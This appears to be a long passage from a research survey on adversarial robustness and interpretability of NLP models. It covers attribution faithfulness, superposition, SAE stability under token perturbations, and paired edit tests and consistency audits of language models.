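FLAT produced higher agreement than both alternatives in all 32 combinations, but it trains the model to treat the swapped words as equally important, so this result mostly confirms that the training worked. Its results against attacks not used in training are more informative. On SST-2, a CNN trained with FLAT on TextFooler's texts kept 42.6% accuracy under PWWS, compared with 8.7% for ordinary adversarial training and 8.3% for normal training. BERT gained much less, with corresponding accuracies of 15.9%, 13.0% and 11.7%.

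Attributions can also be consistent but wrong. "Cure" is a synonym of "treat" only in the medical sense, yet the FLAT-trained LSTM labelled both versions of the Tosca review positive with similar attributions, so it presumably counts "cure" as praise. FLAT computes a word's importance from its vector alone, so it can't account for the word's sense in context. This example fits the learned-substitutions explanation better than the explanation that the model understands text better. Chen and Ji did not test whether their models still respond to antonyms.

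### Deletion scores after adversarial training

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* claims that A2T, its training method based on word swaps, makes classifiers more interpretable. It tests this by deleting up to ten words from each of 1,000 texts per dataset, in order of their LIME scores, and measuring the average drop in the classifier's confidence (AOPC). For BERT, A2T raised the AOPC from 7.78 to 10.74 on IMDB, from 33.43 to 34.25 on short film reviews and from 12.78 to 13.18 on Yelp, apparently in percentage points. Only the IMDB gain is sizeable, and the paper doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs.

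Some of the other scores suggest a problem with the measurement. RoBERTa scored between −1.13 and 0.45 with every training method, which would mean that deleting the ten words LIME ranked as most important hardly affected its confidence, even in short reviews. A BERT model trained with back-translation was as accurate as the other BERT models but scored 0.39 on the short reviews, where the others all scored above 32. The paper suggests that RoBERTa may be less interpretable than BERT, but LIME may have picked the wrong words, or the classifier may give confident predictions for almost any fragment of a text.

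Even perfect attributions can produce different AOPC scores, as Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show with two linear models:

$$f_1=0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4$$
$$f_2=0.0x_1+0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4$$

When all four inputs are 1, both models output 1, and the weights are the correct attributions. Deleting the inputs of $f_1$ one at a time, from most to least important, lowers its output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. For $f_2$, the total drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second model scores higher only because it depends mostly on one input.

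A gain in AOPC after robust training could therefore mean that the classifier relies on fewer words. Training that spreads the decision over more words, as the word-influence graphs suggested for vector shifts, would lower the score without making the attributions less faithful. Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of deletion could produce for a given model and text, then rescaling the score to that range. A2T's scores lack this correction. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa trained on IMDB and 0.8 for a BERT trained on Yelp. Rescaling often changed which model looked more faithful, but rarely changed the ranking of attribution methods within a model.

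Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (*Robust Infidelity*, 2023) checked A2T's claim on 32 adversarially trained classifiers, one for each combination of two models (BERT and RoBERTa), four datasets and four attacks. They masked words in order of importance until the label changed, and calculated fidelity as 100% minus the average share of words masked. They conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect on this score.

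In their results, however, the change in fidelity varied by dataset. On unaltered texts from two collections of online comments, where the task is to detect toxicity, fidelity rose by 11 to 82 points for all 16 adversarially trained classifiers. On SST-2 and a set of tweets about climate change, it rose for seven classifiers and fell for nine, always by less than four points.

The large gains in fidelity may not be improvements. About 91% of the comments in one of the toxicity collections are harmless, and masking words in a harmless comment almost never makes it toxic. A good classifier should therefore keep the same label as words are masked, as the normally trained RoBERTa did for 86% of the comments tested. A classifier that starts to call harmless comments toxic once enough words are missing is too sensitive, but this error raises its fidelity score. Crothers and colleagues therefore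 propose calling the score "sensitivity to iterative masking".

The reduced-sensitivity explanation predicts that robust classifiers should respond less when important words disappear. Neither A2T's BERT models nor the 32 classifiers show a general drop in this response. That agrees with the antonym tests by Chen, Ji and Evans, in which A2T did not clearly increase under-sensitivity, although responding to a missing word is not the same as responding to its opposite.

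### Input reduction

Deleting the least important words first reveals a different problem. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a method they call input reduction, repeatedly removing the word with the lowest importance score for as long as the prediction stayed the same. The remaining words usually don't justify the prediction, although one would expect them to.

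One SNLI example pairs "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" with "Two man is dancing on the street". The model correctly answered "contradiction" with 97.7% confidence. It gave the same answer with 70.6% confidence when the second sentence was cut to "dancing", although that word agrees with the first sentence. A reading-comprehension model's confidence rose from 78% to 91% when the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did".

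The reduced sentences averaged 1.5 words for SNLI and 2.3 for reading comprehension. Human scores on the reading questions fell from 80.6 to 31.7 after reduction, and people found the reduced questions hardly more meaningful than questions shortened at random. Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about fragments. They found similar results for sentiment classification.

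Attributions also shift as words are removed. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, after only one supposedly unimportant word was removed. A leave-one-out score measures the effect of deleting one word from one particular text, and it can change completely when another word is removed.

Feng and colleagues' remedy was to train the models further on reduced texts $\tilde{x}$, maximising

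$$\sum_{(x,y)}\log f(y\mid x)+\lambda\sum_{\tilde{x}}H\big(f(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})\big)$$

The entropy $H$ is highest when the model spreads its confidence evenly over all answers, so the second term rewards uncertainty about fragments. After training with this term, reduced reading comprehension questions averaged 5.0 words, and people scored 51.6 on them. The question about Tesla now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?". Accuracy on ordinary texts stayed about the same. On SNLI, the average reduced length rose only slightly, from 1.5 words to 2.2. Training on randomly shortened texts did not help, so the choice of fragments mattered.

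This remedy teaches the model to react when the evidence for its answer is gone, which is almost the opposite of what training on synonyms aims to do. Feng and colleagues did not apply input reduction to adversarially trained models. Input reduction would be a good test of such models, because a classifier that had become less responsive to every edit should keep its prediction on even shorter fragments.

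### Deletion without unusual texts

The same overconfidence undermines deletion tests. Crothers and colleagues masked the words of "The beautiful images and solemn words" in order of importance. Confidence in the positive label fell from 99.1% to 71.7% after three words, then climbed back to 94.8% when only "words" was left. They also found that masking moves a text's representation away from those of ordinary texts in the dataset. A deletion score therefore depends partly on how a model treats inputs unlike its training data.

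One solution is to train the classifier on texts with missing words before testing any attributions. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends this and found that it made the shortened texts much less unusual for the model. But the extra training also changes the classifier, which makes it harder to tell what an earlier robust training method did to it.

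Another method is to replace important words with fluent alternatives. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a separate text editor to do this. For an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma language model, texts with masked or erased words often fell outside the normal range of inputs, while the edited texts stayed within it. Fluent replacements that change the label would also resemble the meaning-changing edits that distinguish better understanding from reduced sensitivity.

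### Explanations that register an attack

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, avoid deletion altogether. If an attack changes the prediction, they argue, the model's reasoning must have changed, so a faithful attribution should change too. They define the adversarial sensitivity of an attribution method as the average distance between its scores for the original text and the attacked one:

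$$d=1-\frac{\tau+1}{2}$$

In this formula, $\tau$ is a version of Kendall's tau that can compare texts with different numbers of word pieces. The distance is 0 for identical rankings, about 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for reversed ones. Manna and Sett ran attacks that swapped words, altered characters, or changed names and numbers. The table gives their results for BERT, and the distances in it are for the word-swap attacks. Comprehensiveness is a deletion score like AOPC, and SHAP estimates a word's effect in combination with different sets of other words.

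| Attribution method | Comprehensiveness, SST-2 | Adversarial sensitivity, SST-2 | Adversarial sensitivity, AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Gradient × input | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.56 |

The two tests' results differ most for plain gradients, which do moderately well on deletion but barely change when an attack succeeds. Manna and Sett say their test can expose unfaithful methods but can't prove a method faithful.

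High scores may also have a trivial cause. With two labels, the confidences add up to 1, so a word that raises "positive" by 0.3 lowers "negative" by 0.3. Attributions for the predicted label therefore change sign whenever an attack flips that label, even if every word has the same effect as before. This would explain distances well above 0.5 on SST-2. It is also consistent with the lower values for the same methods on AG's News, which has four labels.

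Chen and Ji count similar attributions for the original and attacked texts as a success, while Manna and Sett count them as a failure. These views are compatible if they apply to different texts. When an attack fails, a classifier that represents meaning better should rely on corresponding words in both versions. When an attack succeeds, a faithful attribution should show what changed. Manna and Sett use only successful attacks, but Chen and Ji average over both kinds. A rise in their agreement scores after robust training could therefore come from more consistent reasons or from fewer successful attacks.

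## Features, superposition and circuits under adversarial training

Word attributions link a prediction to words in the input but leave out the computation in between. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study that computation, usually by looking for features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as praise or a mention of football. Some argue that networks are easy to attack because they store too many features in too few dimensions, and that adversarial training reduces this crowding. Most of the evidence comes from toy models and image classifiers. The most direct test on text, from September 2026, used a language model that predicts the next word, not a classifier.

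### Three features in two dimensions

Most of this research assumes that a feature is a direction in activation space. If feature $i$ has direction $f_i$ (a vector of length 1) and strength $a_i$ in a given text, the activation vector is

$$h=\sum_i a_i f_i$$

A later layer can read the strength of feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto that feature's direction:

$$f_j\cdot h = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(f_i\cdot f_j)$$

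The first term is the correct strength. The second, called interference, is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, but a space with $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ perpendicular directions. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. It works because most features are absent from most inputs, which usually keeps interference small.

Suppose a film-review classifier stores three features in two dimensions: praise at (1, 0), courtroom scenes at (0.6, 0.8) and music at (0.6, −0.8). Both topics overlap with praise by 0.6, so the classifier ignores any praise reading below 0.5. A review without praise that mentions a courtroom at strength 0.5 has the vector (0.3, 0.4) and a praise reading of 0.3, which the classifier ignores. If an attacker adds a mention of music at strength 0.5, the vector becomes (0.6, 0) and the classifier registers praise at 0.6. A review with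 praise at 0.6 and neither topic has the same vector, so no later layer can tell the two reviews apart.

In a larger network, an attacker can spread the change over many features. If 100 features each overlap with praise by 0.05, raising each by 0.1 moves the praise reading by 0.5. An attacker who can adjust every pixel of an image can choose a combination that adds up this way, but swapping synonyms offers far fewer options, so interference may matter less for word substitution.

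### Superposition and robustness in toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link in both directions. Their toy model compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat{x}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, which removes some of the interference. The model stores more features when they are rarer in the data. Gorton and Lewis measure superposition as features per dimension, calculated by dividing the sum of the squared weights in $W$ by 20.

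Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models on data that varied in how rare the features were, then attacked each model with changes of up to 10% of the average input length. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where pairs of features pointed in opposite directions. Making features rarer also changes the test data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the models with more superposition look less vulnerable.

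For the reverse test, Gorton and Lewis trained models on equal parts of ordinary and attacked inputs. These models stored fewer features per dimension than normal models. In the pair of models they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about half as large in the robust model as in the normal one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which introduced this kind of model, had already reported that adversarial training reduces superposition, but removing it completely required attacks as large as 80% of the input's length. Gorton and Lewis's robust models also withstood attacks better than expected from their remaining superposition, so the number of stored features doesn't fully explain their robustness.

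The true features of a real network are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for their image experiments. An SAE is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation vector from a few of them. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on ResNet18 classifiers hardened to different degrees against pixel changes. With the same number of dictionary entries per vector, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately.

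Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for it. A robust network's activations might instead vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the features within those directions were just as crowded. Gorton and Lewis had no way to reduce superposition directly in ResNet18, so for images they tested only the effect of robustness on superposition.

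### Attacks that follow the overlap

If attacks exploit interference, the overlaps between features should predict which changes an attacker makes. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) first tested this on an artificial task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input contains some evidence for every class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. They could recompute the correct label after any change, so they knew that every successful attack caused a real error, a check that is rarely possible with text.

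Their linear network squeezes the input through fewer dimensions than there are classes. The best small change for turning class $j$ into class $k$ is

$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

where $W_e$ compresses the input and $w_c$ is the direction from which the network reads class $c$. Evidence for an unrelated class also changes if that class's direction overlaps with $w_k-w_j$.

Attacks found by gradient search closely matched the change predicted by this formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. The similarity for random directions was about zero. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

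The overlaps also explained when an attack on one network worked on another. When the training data had no correlations between classes, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations led every network to nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the final one. They compared each attack's effect on the classes it did not target with the effect predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network was also much less accurate (58.7% compared with 89.3%). Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

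This mechanism can't explain attacks on a BERT sentiment classifier, which has 768 dimensions for two labels and no third class to interfere. Features in the classifier's earlier layers may still overlap, but the study's main experiments cover only the class directions at the end of a network.

### Cleaner features or fewer features

The classifier in the film-review example could remove the interference in two ways. With a third dimension, it could keep all three features and make them perpendicular. With only two dimensions, it could drop music and move courtroom scenes to (0, 1), leaving two features that no longer interfere.

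Cleaner features would support the better-understanding explanation, as long as the classifier kept every feature relevant to the label. It would then no longer treat a change of topic as praise, but would still treat "dreadful" as criticism. The effect of having fewer features depends on which ones disappear. Losing a feature for music would not harm a sentiment classifier, but losing one for negation would make it under-sensitive, as the reduced-sensitivity explanation predicts. Merging separate features for "wonderful" and "wondrous" would also reduce the number of features, and would fit the learned-substitutions explanation if such merging happened only for synonyms seen in training.

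*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) examined which features disappear, again in toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Elimadi labelled 30 strong features robust and the other 70, which were one-thirtieth as strong, non-robust. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested, while normal training kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

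The settings made this outcome likely. The attack could change an input by a total of roughly 1, while no weak feature exceeded 0.2, so the attack could outweigh any of them. Dropping a weak feature also adds little to the reconstruction error. The result suggests that adversarial training discards features that are small relative to the attack, regardless of what they mean. The toy task has no labels, so it can't show whether the lost features would have mattered to a classifier. A weak feature could still be decisive in a text classifier, as the word "not" often is.

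Adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features, however. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculate each SAE feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation and define the effective number of features as

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Four equally active features count as 4, while four with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as about 2.6. Dividing this count, $F$, by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In toy models, this measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the models' weights.

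Bereska and colleagues then measured the effective number of features in adversarially trained image classifiers. Adversarial training increased this number by up to a factor of two on tasks with two classes, but cut it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Networks with a single layer of eight units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in late layers. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity gain defensive features, while those without it must lose some features.

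This account may be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's results, since their ResNet18 had to separate 1,000 classes and would have had less spare capacity. The two measures can also give conflicting results for the same network. The effective number rises if activation spreads more evenly over the same features, even if an SAE can reconstruct the activations more accurately.

Bereska and colleagues measured only one language model, Pythia-70M, and it had not undergone adversarial training. Having only two labels is therefore not enough reason to expect a sentiment classifier to gain features as the two-class image networks did.

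### A language model after adversarial training

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, moved from toy models to text. Starting from the same copy of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), Elimadi trained one version normally and six with embedding-based adversarial training, all on the same billion tokens of web text. Worst-case shifts in the word embeddings raised the prediction loss by 0.36 in the most robust version, compared with 1.64 in the normal one.

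In the main test, the model had to predict a name, such as "Anna" after "Anna and Tom left, and Tom gave the keys to". Both versions were right more than 99% of the time, so any internal differences do not reflect a difference in accuracy on this task.

SAE reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model than for the normal one. At the relevant words of the test prompts, 1,196 SAE features were active in the robust model, 26% fewer than the 1,612 in the normal one. The SAEs for both models used an average of 32 features per token in training, so the lower total probably means the robust model reuses the same features more often across prompts.

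Elimadi also compared the models' circuits, the parts of the network that carry out the task. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections between its components, counted in the way Elimadi counts them. The program scores each connection's importance, keeps the top $k$ as they are, and gives the rest the values they would have if the two names were swapped. The faithfulness of the remaining circuit is

$$F(k)=\frac{Y_k-Y_{\text{swapped}}}{Y_{\text{full}}-Y_{\text{swapped}}}$$

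where $Y$ is the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one. A circuit that works as well as the full model scores 100%.

| Connections kept | Faithfulness: normal | Faithfulness: robust |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 73% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 99% |

At a cutoff of 85%, the robust and normal models' circuits each need 1,000 connections. At 90%, the robust model needs 1,000 and the normal one 4,000, and at 95% they need 2,000 and 16,000. Four robust versions passed a check that their robustness did not depend on a weak attack, and all four needed fewer connections than the normal model at 90% and 95%. A second pair of models, trained on different web text, gave the same result.

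The size of the robust model's advantage is less certain than its direction. With 2,000 connections, the normal model misses the 90% cutoff by about one point, so a slightly lower cutoff would halve the fourfold gap. The robust model's score also falls from 97% to 92% when the circuit grows from 2,000 to 4,000 connections, so the point where it first crosses 95% is an unreliable measure of circuit size. With 512 connections or fewer, the normal model mostly scores higher, so a cleaner set of features does not guarantee a simpler circuit at every level of detail.

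A second task suggests that the robust model lost something useful. Given a phrase such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17", the model should complete the year with a number above 32. The score is the probability of later years minus that of earlier ones. It generally fell as robustness increased, from 0.67 in the normal model to 0.44 in the most robust one. If neighbouring numbers have similar word vectors, training a model to ignore small shifts in those vectors could make it less sensitive to the difference between the numbers. The robust model also used 36% fewer SAE features on this task, but Elimadi cautions that this could reflect its weaker ability rather than cleaner features.

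The results on the two tasks are consistent with a mixture of cleaner features and fewer features. They provide little evidence about synonyms, because Elimadi measured robustness only to shifts in the word vectors, and in BERT this kind of robustness did not reliably protect against word swaps.

### How stable SAE features are

Any argument based on SAE features assumes that those features reflect what the network represents. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3, language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on texts that included items from AG's News and SST-2. They replaced or added a single token, chosen to change the SAE features as much as possible, and compared the most active features before and after.

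Only about 20% to 30% of those features stayed the same. When the program aimed for the features of an unrelated text, one token could nearly double the overlap with that text. It could also switch off about 90% of the individual features it targeted.

Some of these tokens may have changed the meaning of the text, in which case the features should have changed too. Li and colleagues therefore trained linear probes on the language models' own activations to detect one broad property per dataset, such as positive sentiment. After the attacks, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. Li and colleagues conclude that the instability lies mainly in the SAEs. This conclusion is plausible, but a probe for overall sentiment can stay accurate while many finer details of the activations change.

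They also asked another language model to replace one word per text with a synonym, with no adversarial aim. On average, 66% to 73% of the most active features stayed the same, and none of the individual features they tracked switched on or off. Part of the change may come from the measure, since a large dictionary can contain several features with nearly the same meaning, and a small shift in the activations could swap one for another.

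This problem is less likely to affect Elimadi's feature counts, because both models processed the same unaltered prompts and the robust model used fewer features with each of three separately trained SAEs. The problem is more serious when comparing an original text with its attacked version. Gorton and Lewis found that a strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage of ResNet18 from 126 to 351, which they attribute to interference. The increase may instead have occurred because the SAE worked poorly on unfamiliar activations, but Li and colleagues studied text, so their results can't show that this happened with images.

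If a synonym swap changes a text classifier's SAE features, that is only weak evidence that the classifier misunderstood the new word, since an ordinary swap can change about 30% of the top features. Similar features also wouldn't prove that the classifier treats two texts as having the same meaning, because a single token can make the features of unrelated texts more alike.

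## What a robustness evaluation needs to measure

A classifier that labels every review as positive ignores the text completely, but a score that only counts unchanged predictions rates it as perfect.

A classifier can have high accuracy and perfect robustness to word replacements, yet fail every edit that changes a review's meaning. For example, a copying classifier could be built on a BERT model that labels 94% of test reviews correctly. Given any text, it would find the test review with the closest wording and return BERT's label for that review. Each test review's closest match is itself, so the copying classifier would be as accurate as BERT. Because two test reviews rarely differ by only a few words, an attack that replaces a few words would leave the closest match, and therefore the label, unchanged. The classifier would return the same label even if changing one word reversed the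 reviewer's verdict. Only a test that includes meaning-changing edits can reveal this failure.

### Two rates instead of one

Paired measurement starts from a text $x$ that the classifier $f$ labels correctly and makes two edited versions. One, $x_s$, keeps the correct label, and the other, $x_a$, changes it. The test then records how often the prediction changes in each case:

$$F=P\big(f(x_s)\neq f(x)\big),\qquad H=P\big(f(x_a)\neq f(x)\big)$$

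$F$ is the false alarm rate and measures over-sensitivity. $H$ is the hit rate, and $1-H$ measures under-sensitivity. A synonym attack estimates only $F$.

| Classifier | False alarms ($F$) | Hits ($H$) |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same label | 0% | 0% |
| Changes its label after any edit | 100% | 100% |
| Changes its label at random half the time | 50% | 50% |
| Responds correctly to every edit | 0% | 100% |

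In the first three rows the two rates are equal, so the classifier does not distinguish between the two kinds of edit. Reduced sensitivity lowers both rates, whereas better understanding lowers $F$ while $H$ stays the same or rises.

With more than two labels, a changed prediction can still be wrong. If an edit turns an entailment in MNLI into a contradiction, a classifier that switches to "neutral" is credited for changing its prediction even though the new label is incorrect. A stricter measure counts the pairs for which the classifier labels both the original and the edited text correctly.

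*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies paired measurement to models that score how well a caption fits an image. It measures how much the score changes when the caption is paraphrased, and how far it falls when the caption has the wrong object, colour or number. A model that gives every caption the same score has no paraphrase error, but also no gap between its scores for true and false captions.

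### BERT's results as signal detection

Signal detection theory offers a way to combine the two rates. Psychologists use it for tasks such as reporting faint tones, where a cautious listener has few false alarms but also misses many tones. The theory separates this caution from the ability to hear. Applied to edits, it assumes that each edit produces some amount of internal evidence that the label has changed, and that the classifier switches its prediction when the evidence passes a threshold. If the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of edit, the distance between the two averages, in units of that spread, is

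$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A $d'$ of 0 means the classifier cannot separate the two kinds of edit.

Both rates for BERT come from the MNLI attacks by Chen and colleagues. The false alarm rate is the success rate of the synonym attack, and the hit rate is 100% minus the success rate of the antonym attack. Chen and colleagues did not calculate $d'$, so the last two columns are this report's calculations.

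| Training | False alarms | Hits | Difference in points | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.6% | 42.5% | 5.9 | 0.15 |
| A2T | 21.7% | 43.5% | 21.8 | 0.62 |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 36.7% | 26.1 | 0.91 |
| Balanced (synonyms and antonyms) | 25.7% | 65.8% | 40.1 | 1.06 |

For SAFER, $z(0.367)$ is −0.34 and $z(0.106)$ is −1.25, so $d'$ is 0.91. SAFER therefore separates synonyms from antonyms better than normal training does, although it misses more antonyms. For RoBERTa on MNLI, $d'$ is 0.35 with normal training, 0.84 with SAFER and 1.04 with balanced training. For BERT on QQP, the values are 0.93, 1.66 and 1.99, in the same order.

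SAFER appears to have raised BERT's threshold for changing its prediction, as the reduced-sensitivity explanation predicts, but also improved the separation ($d'$). If it had only raised the threshold, leaving $d'$ at 0.15, BERT would have reacted to every antonym swap in about 14% of pairs at a false alarm rate of 10.6%, rather than the 36.7% observed.

These values are only indicative, mainly because both attacks search for worst cases. A synonym attack succeeds if any of its rewordings changes the prediction, and an antonym attack succeeds if any of its swaps fails to change it. A hypothetical classifier that changes its prediction after 1% of synonym rewordings and 80% of antonym swaps has a $d'$ of about 3.2. If the attacks can try 45 independent rewordings and four independent swaps per text, its false alarm rate rises to $1-0.99^{45}$, or 36%, and its hit rate falls to $0.8^4$, or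 41%. These rates are close to normal BERT's and give a $d'$ of about 0.1. A low $d'$ under attack therefore doesn't mean that a classifier confuses typical synonyms with typical antonyms.

The two attacks also differed in how many words they could change and which pairs they covered, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

The comparison also favours SAFER, which trained on the same kind of synonyms as the attack used. A model that memorises a synonym list can lower its false alarm rate and raise its $d'$ without representing meaning any better. If an attack with unfamiliar synonyms succeeded on 31% of pairs, SAFER's $d'$ would fall to 0.15, the value for normal training in the table. Balanced training has a similar advantage on both attacks.

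### Contrast sets, CheckList and HELM

Researchers have used both kinds of edit in ordinary evaluation for several years. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, for which experts slightly edit test examples by hand, usually changing the correct label. They built them for ten datasets, including IMDB. Their strictest measure, contrast consistency, is the share of sets in which a model labels every version correctly. A classifier that always gives the same label scores zero if each set contains at least two correct labels.

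Expert editing produces fewer doubtful labels than automatic antonym swaps. But it is slow, so contrast sets are small, and the editors do not search for each model's weaknesses. A model can therefore do well on a contrast set and still fail under attack.

CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues also published in 2020, organises tests by the ability they examine, such as negation, and by what should happen to the output. One kind of test uses short, simple examples with known labels. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction, such as replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the prediction a certain way, or at least not the opposite way. Adding "You are lame" to the tweet should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. A constant classifier passes this test because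 its prediction never changes, so a directional test needs to require a change in the right direction.

HELM, a large evaluation of language models that Stanford researchers released in 2022, calls the two properties invariance and equivariance. A model is equivariant if its output changes to match a change in its input. HELM tested invariance with automatic edits such as typing errors. For equivariance it used existing contrast sets, which covered only IMDB and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Tests of invariance are far more common, partly because programs can add harmless typing errors to almost any dataset, whereas editing a text so that its correct answer changes usually takes someone who understands the task.

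### Auditing by true and false positive rates

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, extend paired measurement to models that write free text. These models usually pick words partly at random, so two answers to the same question can differ even without an edit. The method has to separate the effect of an edit from this variation:

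1. Sample several answers to the original question and the same number to the edited one.
2. Convert each answer into a vector with a separate embedding model, and compute the cosine similarity between pairs of answers.
3. Compare the similarities among the original answers with the similarities between original and edited answers. The size of the difference is the effect of the edit.
4. Shuffle all the answers between the two groups many times and recompute the effect. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that produce an effect at least as large as the real one.

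The auditor declares a change when the p-value falls below a chosen limit. To test this method, Rauba and colleagues asked language models for advice about patients' risk of heart disease. Control edits, such as a new name for the patient, should not affect the advice, while target edits, such as a cholesterol value that puts the patient in another risk group, should change it. The false positive rate is the share of control edits for which the auditor declares a change, and the true positive rate is the same share for target edits.

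Raising the limit on the p-value increases both rates. Plotting one rate against the other gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) summarises how well the model separates the two kinds of edit. The AUC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for none. A model that always gives the same answer has a p-value of 1 for every edit, so its AUC is 0.5 despite its perfect consistency.

The best model can depend on how many false alarms the user accepts. At a false positive rate of 1%, Phi-3 detected the most target edits, but at 5% Mistral-7B did. Rauba and colleagues therefore recommend the AUC only for comparing models on the same task.

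The audit has two weaknesses as a test of understanding. It checks whether the advice changed, but not whether the new advice is right. It also depends on the embedding model. Sentence encoders can give texts with opposite meanings very similar vectors, as Chiang and Lee found for the encoder that TextFooler uses. If "start the drug" and "stop the drug" have similar vectors, the audit may miss a reversal of the advice. Text classifiers don't have this problem because an auditor can compare their labels directly.

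### Consistency in large language models

Researchers now often test large language models by paraphrasing questions and counting how often the answers change. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, did this for 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. GPT-4.1 Mini, one of the models tested, wrote the paraphrases. The researchers kept a paraphrase only if GPT-4.1 Mini judged it equivalent to the original question and a separate classifier found that each entailed the other. People then checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with 92% to 98% of these decisions, depending on the dataset.

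Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, even though many individual answers changed. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 answered 52.3% correctly in the original wording and 52.7% by majority vote over all wordings. Yet the majority grade differed from the original grade on 16.5% of questions, and in 30.8% of the paraphrase sets, at least two wordings received different grades.

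A model can be consistent across paraphrases and still be wrong. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, scored 0.0% on the factual questions of SimpleQA, both in the original wording and averaged over the paraphrases, so its accuracy was stable. Faghih and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also counting the questions that a model answers correctly in every wording, a measure on which a consistently wrong model scores zero.

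A simple calculation shows how accuracy and consistency are related. If a model has the same chance $p$ of answering any wording correctly, independently each time, two wordings get the same grade with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

This is 50% when $p$ is 0.5, but 90.5% when $p$ is 0.95 or 0.05. A model can therefore be highly consistent because it is nearly always right or because it is nearly always wrong. Real models show both patterns. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of questions across paraphrases, and that the more consistent models were often less accurate. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) ties robustness to how well models perform a task, and reports that models were much more consistent than a random baseline on every benchmark tested.

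Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, give another example of models with stable results but low accuracy. They asked 24 models 108 simple logic questions about geometric figures, each in four versions. Most models did little better than the 50.9% baseline, but their results rarely differed significantly between versions. With worked examples in the prompt, the small model Gemma 1.1 2B scored exactly 49.07% on all four versions, the score a model gets by giving the less common answer to every question in a version.

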